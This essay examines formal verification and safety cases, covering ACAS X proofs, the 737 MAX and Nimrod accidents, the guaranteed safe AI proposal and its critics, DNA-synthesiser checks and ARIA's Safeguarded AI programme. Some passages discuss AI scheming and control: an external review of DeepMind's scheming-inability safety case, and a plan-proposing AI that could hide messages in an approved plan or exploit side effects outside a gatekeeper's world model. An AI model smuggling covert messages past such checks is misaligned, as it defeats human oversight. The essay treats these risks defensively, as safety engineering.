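The best-documented use of formal proof inside an aviation project is on ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to prevent mid-air collisions. It advises a pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, who worked with its developers, set out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) to prove that two aircraft never have a near collision. Aviation authorities count it as a near collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

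Their model includes the pilot. In the model, the pilot responds to most advisories within five seconds, accelerates vertically at g/4 (a quarter of gravity) or more, and then keeps to the advised speed. If the system strengthens an advisory, the pilot responds within three seconds and accelerates at g/3 or more. These figures come from the ACAS X specification. Before responding, the pilot may do the wrong thing, accelerating up or down at g/3.

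Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at g/4, about 8 ft/s², the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that speed and climbs 39 feet in that time. It climbs the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds.

| What the pilot does after the advisory | Time until the aircraft is 100 feet higher than the other |
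|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for five seconds, then responds | 10.6 seconds |
| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for five seconds, then responds | 29.7 seconds |

The climb is safe if this time runs out before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues worked out such a condition for each advisory, covering every height, speed and distance, and called the situations that satisfy it the advisory's safe region. They proved that there is no near collision, however many advisories follow, if the encounter starts in the current advisory's safe region and the system issues each new advisory only from within that new advisory's safe region.

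The theorem also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, that the system knows both positions exactly, and that the pilot follows the system's instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and the older system, TCAS, gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

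### Billions of counterexamples

The theorem applies to any system that respects the safe regions, but nobody had designed ACAS X to do so. It looks up its advice in a table that a computer had optimised to make collisions unlikely without alerting pilots too often. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked 648,591,384,375 table entries against the safe regions. They had turned each region into a formula that needs only arithmetic, and proved it equivalent to the original definition, so that a computer could check an entry without simulating the flight that follows.

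With a three-second delay, 2.3% of the situations, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, in which the table's advisory was outside its safe region although some other advisory would have been inside. The remaining 97.7% include situations in which no advisory could satisfy the condition, so they cannot all be called safe.

In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet higher, descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changes course, they pass through the same height before they meet, and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table's advice was "Do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off in the path of the descending aircraft, and about 22 seconds later the two would be 67 feet apart. The cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would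 meet, which the developers began improving.

Many other counterexamples were less alarming. The first theorem requires advice that remains safe if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice a second later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a second theorem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still keep the aircraft safely apart. They repeated the check under 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the combination.

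Assuming that the pilot responds after a short delay instead of immediately reduced the number of counterexamples, even though slower pilots can't make flying safer. A situation counts as a counterexample only if better advice exists, and with a slower pilot there are more situations in which no better advice exists.

Jeannin and colleagues also call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The computer interpolates between entries in flight, so an advisory can be best in the middle of a cell even if it is best at none of the corners. The check also ignored adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later relaxed the assumption about straight flight by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may also manoeuvre and unintentionally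 get in the way.

This work gave the ACAS X developers precise situations to examine, and they changed the design as a result, but it does not prove that ACAS X prevents collisions. The FAA also had an independent verification and validation team for ACAS X from 2013, according to *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017).

### Safety cases

In many industries, especially in Britain, the operator has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to explain how evidence such as a proof, a table of test results and a maintenance plan supports that conclusion, because the evidence doesn't establish it by itself. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They emphasise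 that engineers should start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a record of facts, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. For the train, the top claim might be "Trains of this type stop before their limit on this line." The braking theorem supports this claim only together with others, such as "The brakes deliver at least 0.9 m/s²", which need evidence from the track. In Li and colleagues' terms, a safety case records the assumptions that connect the model guarantee with the system claim.

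A long list of supporting evidence can still lead to a false conclusion. In 2021 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in which people must also record their doubts. They call a doubt that could overturn part of the argument a *defeater*. If the evidence about the brakes consists of 300 good stops, the fact that all of them took place in summer is a defeater. The engineers can answer it with tests on autumn leaves, limit the claim to summer, or leave the doubt on record for whoever makes the decision, but they may not delete it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that would change the conclusion.

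The method also has people weigh evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the brakes were weak only on wet leaves, 300 summer stops would have gone just as well, so those stops are little evidence that the train is safe all year.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes outsiders using the method. Google DeepMind had argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. One premise was that such harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and looked for counterexamples to this premise. They found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight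 Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything.

The examples undermine the premise that ordinary oversight stops everyone except experts in deception. They don't show that Gemini was dangerous, since accidents differ from deliberate harm. The reviewers also drafted counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. They reported that formally weighing the evidence made them think harder, but that the results were "not directly useful". They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model, or exactly which system the case covered.

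### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly adjusting the tail to push the nose down. Nobody had formally verified MCAS, but it met its requirements, so a proof that it did would not have prevented the crashes.

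The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions in a report of September 2019. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull against it, trim the aircraft back and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway tail adjustment. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to classify the failure in normal flight as "major".

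According to Rushby, regulators accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. Classifying the failure as major, on the assumption that pilots would cope, therefore relaxed the requirement by a factor of 10,000 and made it easier to accept a design that relied on one sensor at a time.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, the fault also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The crews had to work out what was wrong during these warnings, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger when they predict what pilots will do.

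The simulator tests supported the assumption about pilots only within a domain where the tail moves and nothing else happens, and the accidents took place outside that domain. Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

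The ACAS X theorem depends on an assumption of the same kind, that pilots respond within five seconds. The response time is a variable in the theorem, so anyone can change it and see how the result changes. This makes the assumption easier to question, but checking it still requires measuring pilots' response times in a cockpit that reproduces all the conditions of a real encounter.

### The Nimrod

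On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, to find dangers like this one. The company listed a fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although the fleet's fault records contained dozens of fuel leaks a year. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had given the Ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent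 adviser, expressed support for the work without having read the reports.

He traced these failures to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that assume the safety case's conclusion before they write it, so writing it becomes paperwork. A long record is evidence of safety, but 300,000 flying hours without such a fire would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one in 100,000 hours. The aircraft had also changed. Engineers hurriedly added air-to-air refuelling during the Falklands War in 1982, and the aircraft's seals were ageing.

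Boeing's assumption about pilots was explicit, and engineers had tested it, though under the wrong conditions. The Nimrod's safety case, however, did not include the assumption that the aircraft was safe as a claim someone had to support. That assumption influenced how carefully people read everything else. Even a complete list of assumptions doesn't protect against this influence, and neither does an independent reviewer who shares the belief.

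### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Evidence that safety cases improve safety is thin. Nobody has assigned them at random to some factories or aircraft and not others. Industries tend to adopt them after a disaster, as the British offshore oil industry did after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, so any improvement that follows could come from new equipment, stricter inspections or the shock of the disaster. Comparisons between industries don't help much either. Civil aviation software achieved its safety record under DO-178B, which sets objectives but doesn't require a safety case. However, aviation differs in too many ways from industries that use safety cases, such as nuclear power, to tell which approach is better.

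In 2011, the system safety specialist Nancy Leveson made the main argument against safety cases, which is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and stop when they have enough. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one, and few examine whether safety cases work. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, has a similar worry and thinks AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

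Feakins and colleagues answer that specialists have long known this problem as "paper safety", and that it comes from writing the argument at the end. If engineers identify hazards from the start and change the design in response, the safety case records work that made the system safer. They criticise much recent work on AI for overlooking this and checking only whether a finished model passes its tests before release. An aircraft engine, they point out, is safe because of many earlier design decisions, not because it passed the tests. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them short enough for people to read. The Ministry of Defence rejected the idea of risk cases.

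The defence is plausible, but if every failure counts as a safety case done badly, no accident could ever count against the method. Assurance 2.0 deals with Leveson's objection more directly by making the search for doubts part of the job. The review of DeepMind's case shows that this search can find flaws the developer had missed, which is evidence that challenging arguments improves them. The claim that better arguments lead to fewer accidents has so far rested mostly on the judgement of people who write and review safety cases for a living.

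Researchers could study part of this question at little expense. They could take finished safety cases, plant false assumptions in them, such as a fuel leak wrongly rated as improbable, and count how many the reviewers find with and without a method like Assurance 2.0. Even if reviewers found few of them, regulators would learn how much to rely on an independent reviewer's signature.

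## Whether AI systems in the physical world can be given guarantees

The computer that stops a train follows a rule that engineers can read. Many newer machines are controlled by neural networks with billions of parameters and work among people, whose behaviour is much harder to model than a brake's. Some AI researchers still want the developers of such machines to provide formal guarantees. Critics reply that nobody can model the machines' surroundings well enough.

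### The proposal

In 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. They use "world model" to include handwritten equations as well as learned simulators, the term's usual meaning.

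Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could show that a train's computer calls for full braking whenever the speed reading exceeds 40 m/s. It could not show that the train then stops before point m, because that depends on the brakes and rails.

The definition sets three conditions. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all potential effects of the AI system and its surroundings relevant to the specification, and over-approximate them where feasible.

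The last condition covers only relevant effects, so a braking theorem can ignore the colour of the seats. But engineers have to know which effects matter before they can leave out the rest. Suppose an AI system plans deliveries and sends requests to other companies' computers. If one of those computers has an undiscovered bug that an ordinary request can trigger, the bug's effect may be relevant, but the model won't include it. Engineers can reduce this problem by restricting what the system may do, for instance by letting it choose only among approved routes.

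The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes a plan, and a separate program, the gatekeeper, lets the plan through only if the verifier establishes that it meets the specification in the world model. This addresses one objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that even a small network of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. With a gatekeeper, the proof is about the plan, not the network. However, a car that changes its plan ten times a second needs a new proof, or at least a new check, each time.

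### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if successfully built. The right-hand column applies their levels to the train.

| Level | World model | What it could mean for a train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network learns to brake from recordings of good stops |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network predicts how the train will respond |
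| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test against models of their own | An AI system proposes braking equations, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to the textbook ones |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that human experts have fully audited | Brake specialists go through every equation and figure |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Someone derives the braking limits from the physics of wheel, rail and brake pad |
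| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | The computer always calls for full braking when its figures violate the braking inequality |

Level 5 can guarantee the least about physical outcomes, even though it looks like the best level, because its guarantees must hold in every possible world. The brakes have failed in some of those worlds, so "the train stops before m" doesn't hold in all of them. A statement about the computer's own output can. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its engineering and weaker ones of the people around it.

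A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that omits detail but keeps every behaviour of the original. For example, a detailed model of a train might include every wheel and brake pad, while a simple one has only position and speed. Each detailed state corresponds to a simple state. The simple model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the detailed train can move from one state to another, the simple model allows the corresponding move. If the detailed train can slow by anything from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s in the next second, the simple model must allow that whole range, and it may also allow 0.8. Every run of the detailed model then has a counterpart in the simple one, so if no simple run passes m, no detailed run does either.

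This is also over-approximation, but it relates one model to another, so it can be proved. Testing whether a model over-approximates a real train takes experiments. At Level 4 the detailed model consists of the laws of physics, so the main remaining empirical assumptions are that those laws apply and that the starting state is described correctly.

Specifications are also ranked, from no specification (0) through hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) to an encoding of everything humans might want in every context (7). Verifiers range from those that give no quantitative guarantee (0) through several kinds of testing to those that produce a proof short enough for people to read and check (10). Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how many of the possible cases remain unexamined.

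Their examples differ greatly in difficulty. For a self-driving car, they suggest a ranked set of driving rules and a smaller core of rules that hold even outside the situations the designers modelled. Engineers can write such rules for the whole car without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. For an AI system that diagnoses diseases, they suggest using a model of the human body as the world model, but nobody has such a model.

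### Whether the model can be good enough

The most detailed criticism came from Andrew Dickson. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen, quotes it and answers it point by point. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any guarantee will concern only a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee about its software, but none about the physical landing.

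Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature itself. Where probabilities are unknown, the model can allow a set of possibilities, which is also how Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people.

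Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The robot still beat most human players, which is evidence that a crude model can support skilled behaviour. But an occasional miss loses the robot only a point, and she notes that the springs come with no certified limit on their error.

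Dickson also objects that a guarantee would need complete data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote, which says that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic without additional facts about human cells. Ammann answers that limits can replace exact values. That works for the train, where an error of 10 metres in its position can be handled by keeping 10 more metres of track clear.

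It works much less well when small errors grow. Suppose an error of one millimetre in an object's position doubles every second. After 10 seconds it is about a metre, and after 20 seconds about a kilometre. An over-approximation has to widen at the same rate. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends an equally accurate prediction by only 10 seconds, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Processes like this are called chaotic, and Ammann accepts that the approach suits areas that have a solid scientific basis and aren't dominated by chaos.

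Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if engineers renew them. In a design called black-box simplex, the computer checks at each step only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. This suits a train, which is usually safe once it has stopped, but it doesn't help with an action that no backup can reverse, such as releasing a virus.

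Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and industrial research, where the behaviour of large groups is often steadier than that of any member. Suppose a million homes each draw 2 kilowatts at a given moment with a probability of 10%. If they act independently, total demand averages 200 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 0.6 megawatts. But when millions of people put the kettle on at half-time in a football match, they aren't acting independently, and a model that assumed they were would badly understate the peak. A guarantee about a grid therefore still needs an assumption about how people behave.

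### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds accepts that a verifier could prove an AI system safe in a world model, but he objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Replacing one problem with another can be useful if the new one is easier to solve. The braking theorem, for example, reduces the problem to measuring a braking rate, which can be done on a test track, so the objection is weak in that case. It is much stronger when nobody knows how to check the world model.

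Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Threat modelling relies on such beliefs too, since anyone who lists dangers has some idea of how each would come about. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all.

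That claim is too strong unless "ensure" means near-certainty. A long series of test stops can put an upper limit on the risk of an overrun without any model of the brakes. The testers have to assume that future stops will resemble the tests, but that is a much weaker requirement than a model of everything relevant. Testing may be the better choice where society can accept one failure in a thousand uses, but it is no substitute where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

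Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs only one that works and can choose one that depends on the parts of the world it understands best. The attacker's knowledge might also sit in a neural network that no person can read, so it wouldn't give engineers a model they could audit.

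### How strong the guarantee has to be

Dickson takes the advocates to be promising failure rates of 0%, which he considers unrealistic. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, and distinguishes several kinds of result. Applied to the train, they would be:

- A yes-or-no proof: in the model, the train never accelerates while its brakes are on.
- A proof of a bound: in the model, the probability of an overrun is at most 1%.
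- A proof of convergence: if a certain calculation ran for long enough, its estimate of that probability would become correct.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI admits all of them. A convergence proof is much weaker than "guaranteed" suggests, because it doesn't establish how accurate the current estimate is. The calculation may not yet have reached the one combination of slope and wet leaves that causes overruns. Ammann acknowledges this limitation.

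A bound on the probability of failure also means less when someone is trying to cause failures. A system that fails on one input in a million will rarely fail if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same argument against relying on tests in adversarial settings, and it applies equally to any proved probability that assumes random inputs.

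The AI system that proposes the plans could be the attacker. It might choose a plan that meets the specification but carries a hidden message or has a side effect that isn't in the model. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI system can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,023 plans are acceptable, there are 1,024 options including a refusal, and the choice can convey 10 bits. Few practical problems have a single acceptable solution, so Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits when a unique solution isn't possible. These limits restrict hidden messages, but even a single plan can do damage through effects the model leaves out.

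Dickson also raises a problem specific to physical machines, which is how to know that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. Ammann proposes using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that a train runs the approved software, but someone still has to inspect the train to check that its brake pads are as thick as the model assumes.

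### Whether known physics is enough

Level 4 depends on physics being complete enough. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing the physicist Sean Carroll among others, argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, though physics as a whole is unfinished. For example, nobody knows how gravity behaves inside a black hole, but a robot's behavior doesn't depend on it. They propose adding a clause to the specification that forbids the system from leaving the domain where the theories hold.

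This seems right for ordinary machines. The standard theory of particles holds for energies up to at least 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves only a few electronvolts. If an unknown force affected brakes, it should also have shown up in far more precise experiments on atoms.

Knowing the laws does not mean knowing what follows from them. Nobody has calculated the freezing point of water from the theory of particles without approximations. Chemists and engineers use a separate model at each scale, choose its approximations to suit the problem, and check the results against measurements. A Level 4 model would need a proved limit on the error at every step from particles to brake pads. Dalrymple and colleagues list the immense amount of computation among the main challenges, and suggest building the model from modules, each approximating the one below it.

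Some people conclude that a guarantee would require simulating every atom, which is also wrong. Consider a weight on a spring, with position x measured from its resting point and speed v:

x' = v, v' = −kx,

where k is positive and depends on the spring and the weight. The quantity v² + kx² changes at the rate 2v(−kx) + 2kxv, which is zero. So if someone pulls the weight 10 centimetres to one side and lets go, kx² can never exceed its starting value, and the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. This holds for all future time, without a simulation. Friction only makes the quantity smaller.

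But the proof holds only if nobody touches the weight. Without friction, someone who pushes it gently in time with its motion can make it swing as far as the spring allows. A model of a machine that works among people must include a limit on what they can do to it, and physics doesn't provide that limit. Nobody knows a comparably simple quantity for an immune system or a street full of drivers, either.

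The Rowhammer attack changes computer memory cells without writing to them, by exploiting electrical effects between neighbouring cells. These effects obey the laws of physics, but a model that treats memory as ones and zeros leaves them out. A better understanding of physics wouldn't have helped until someone thought to include those effects in the model.

### Two ways to check DNA

DNA synthesisers make DNA to order, and someone could use one to build a dangerous virus. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that these machines should carry proofs of safety. Much of the disagreement since then comes from people having different proofs in mind.

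The easier specification is that the machine never makes a DNA sequence on a list of known pathogen sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues include building synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the tasks that don't need complex specifications or world models. A DNA sequence can be written as a string using only four letters, so comparing it with a list is an ordinary programming task, and proving that the program does this correctly is feasible. The physical assumptions are that the machine makes the sequence its computer specifies and that nobody can bypass the check.

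Whether this prevents harm depends on the list. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 variants that differ from it in one letter and more than 10²¹ that differ in ten. Some of these variants are harmless, but others may be as dangerous as the original. A check for exact matches would miss all of them, and a looser check would need a rule for deciding which similarities matter. Buyers can also order short pieces and join them afterwards.

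A stricter machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. It would not make unapproved variants, and the proof would be just as simple. But researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence, and the board would have to decide what is harmless.

Proving that an arbitrary new sequence is harmless is a different task. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for such a proof and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting what a virus does would require simulating an entire human body at the level of molecules.

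Ammann suggests a test between the two. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so one could pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair lets the virus in. If none does, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to model what it would do inside a cell. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. If the virus codes for 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000, there are 90,000 pairs to model.

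This is a good example of over-approximation, and it has the usual drawback, since it would also ban useful gene therapies that need to enter cells. Ammann would therefore allow a flagged sequence if some antibody neutralises it. She accepts that all this is too hard at present.

The test's specification also has faults that better computers wouldn't fix and a complete theory of physics wouldn't reveal. HIV normally needs two different proteins on a cell's surface to get in, so a test that checks each pair separately must flag any strong binding, even if that pair alone wouldn't let the virus in. A gene for a bacterial toxin could pass, because it can do harm without being part of a virus. A virus that infects wheat could also pass.

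The test needs a certified limit on the error in predicting whether two proteins bind, not a simulated body as Dickson supposed. Laboratories will have to determine whether such a limit is possible. Until then, the list of approved sequences is the version that someone could build and prove, and people would have to judge the biology.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In April 2025 nine teams received funding to work on quantitative guarantees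 in such areas, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

That November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had stopped the part of the programme that set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper approach. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be developed without ARIA's money. He had already judged it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

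ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. A further reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, is that the physical demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general chat service, when it still seemed possible that developers would keep the most dangerous models from the public. ARIA now considers that possibility refuted.

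Ammann took over as director and published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs. Physical systems such as energy and transport remain a later goal, and the programme ends in 2027.

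Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and the method has worked there before. In an earlier American programme, software that included the verified seL4 kernel withstood hired attackers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and to secure code that runs on millions of Android devices. In its open call for further projects, ARIA asks for proofs under clearly stated assumptions and has a separate team attack each verified system, which is a sensible way to look for missing assumptions.

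ARIA features one physical project, SAILS, which concerns supply chains for medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising applications. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. This groundwork doesn't yet show that a guarantee has held in operation.

ARIA didn't say it changed course because physical guarantees are impossible, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But one of Dalrymple's reasons for preferring software was that feedback comes much faster there. The critics would expect that, since a team can attack a program thousands of times in a night but needs months to learn whether a model of a supply chain is any good. The physical half of the proposal has been tested less than planned.

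### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but he thought modelling and specification were harder, and that by the time an AI system was capable enough to help with them, it might be too late. Ammann replied that AI assistants would soon help experts write models too.

In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs for widely used software libraries and for the Signal protocol, covering far more code than specialists could have handled by hand. The years that experts need to write proofs are therefore no longer a reason to reject guaranteed safe AI, at least for software.

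AI systems have also begun to write formal models, but so far mainly of programs. Because a program's source code is available, a computer can compare the model with the program on a million random inputs, as Claude's developers did with a Python interpreter. Brakes have no source code, so an AI system can propose equations for them, but somebody has to test the brakes on real trains to find out whether the equations are right.

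Making proofs easier to produce can still help with physical systems by making over-approximations less wasteful. Suppose a railway knows that its trains brake at 1 m/s² or more on dry rails, 0.7 on wet ones and 0.5 on leaves. If it relies on one theorem for the worst case, it must allow 1,600 metres to stop from 40 m/s in all weathers. With a theorem for each condition, it could allow 800 metres in the dry, 1,143 in the wet and 1,600 on leaves. If proofs took almost no effort, the railway could have thousands of such cases, including some for individual trains. But the computer must then determine which case applies, so every gain in efficiency depends on another measurement, and a wrong reading of the rails could cause an overrun that the worst-case stopping distance would have prevented.

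The remaining objections concern questions that no proof settles: which effects are relevant, what counts as harm, whether the starting conditions are within their limits, and whether the actual machine matches its description. If anything, Hatfield-Dodds's objection has become more pressing, because an AI system can now produce a correct proof about a poor model in an afternoon. When a proof took years, the people writing it usually spent part of that time thinking about the model.

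## Who has to understand the model

When a short program can check a proof that an AI system wrote, it may seem that nobody needs to study the model any more. The argument that somebody still does has four steps:

1. Checking a proof confirms only the model guarantee.
2. Anyone who relies on that guarantee for a real system has to judge whether its assumptions hold there.
3. Judging this takes knowledge of what the model contains, what evidence supports it and where that evidence stops.
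4. So whoever relies on the guarantee, or someone they trust, must have this understanding.

People can mean very different things by the conclusion that someone has to understand the braking model. They may mean an expert, such as the engineer who measured the brakes. Or they may mean the official who approves the train for service, or even every passenger who boards it.

### Design rules that anyone can check

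The best objection to the first step is that engineers can put much of what they know about the world into the theorem. Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark proposed DNA synthesisers that carry proofs, uses the example of bridges. About five million bridges are in use, and failures are rare because engineers follow tested rules about structures, loads and materials. If someone writes those rules in Lean, the statement that a design follows them becomes a theorem. A town could then check the proof itself instead of trusting an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. Even an AI system that nobody trusts could produce the design, as long as it also produced the proof.

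Shared rules would greatly reduce the number of people who need to understand the model. If 1,000 bridges follow the same rules, specialists have to study the rules only once. But one mistake in the rules could affect all 1,000.

But the proof would confirm only that a design follows the rules. The town would have to trust that the rules suit its river, that the builders followed the design, and that conditions stay within the range the rules allow for. In March 2024, a container ship that had lost power hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which opened in 1977. The bridge collapsed and six people died. The collapse would not have invalidated a proof that the bridge's design followed the rules of the 1970s.

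Design rules also work partly because the people who use them want the structure to be safe. Suppose the rules fix the strength of every beam but leave some details of the joints to the engineer. An engineer who wants the bridge to stand will make the joints strong. An AI system that searches for the cheapest design within the rules may not, and one that aims to make the bridge fall could deliberately make them weak. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice won't withstand powerful adversaries, and he wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of attackers. Somebody then has to decide what that class includes, which takes the kind of understanding the proof was meant to replace.

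### Checking assumptions from a list

An obvious objection to the second step is that people rely on machines without judging any assumptions. After 3,000 stops without an overrun, a railway has good evidence that its train stops, even if nobody there has heard of the theorem. But the railway is then relying on the test record, not the guarantee. To claim a lower failure rate than the record supports, it needs the theorem, whose conclusion about the train is only as reliable as its assumptions.

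The third step is easier to dispute. Suppose engineers write down four conditions for the braking guarantee: a delay of at most one second, a braking rate of at least 0.9 m/s², a position error of at most 10 metres and a speed error of at most 1 m/s. A technician can measure all four without seeing an equation. If the list is complete, these measurements are the only checks needed before each journey.

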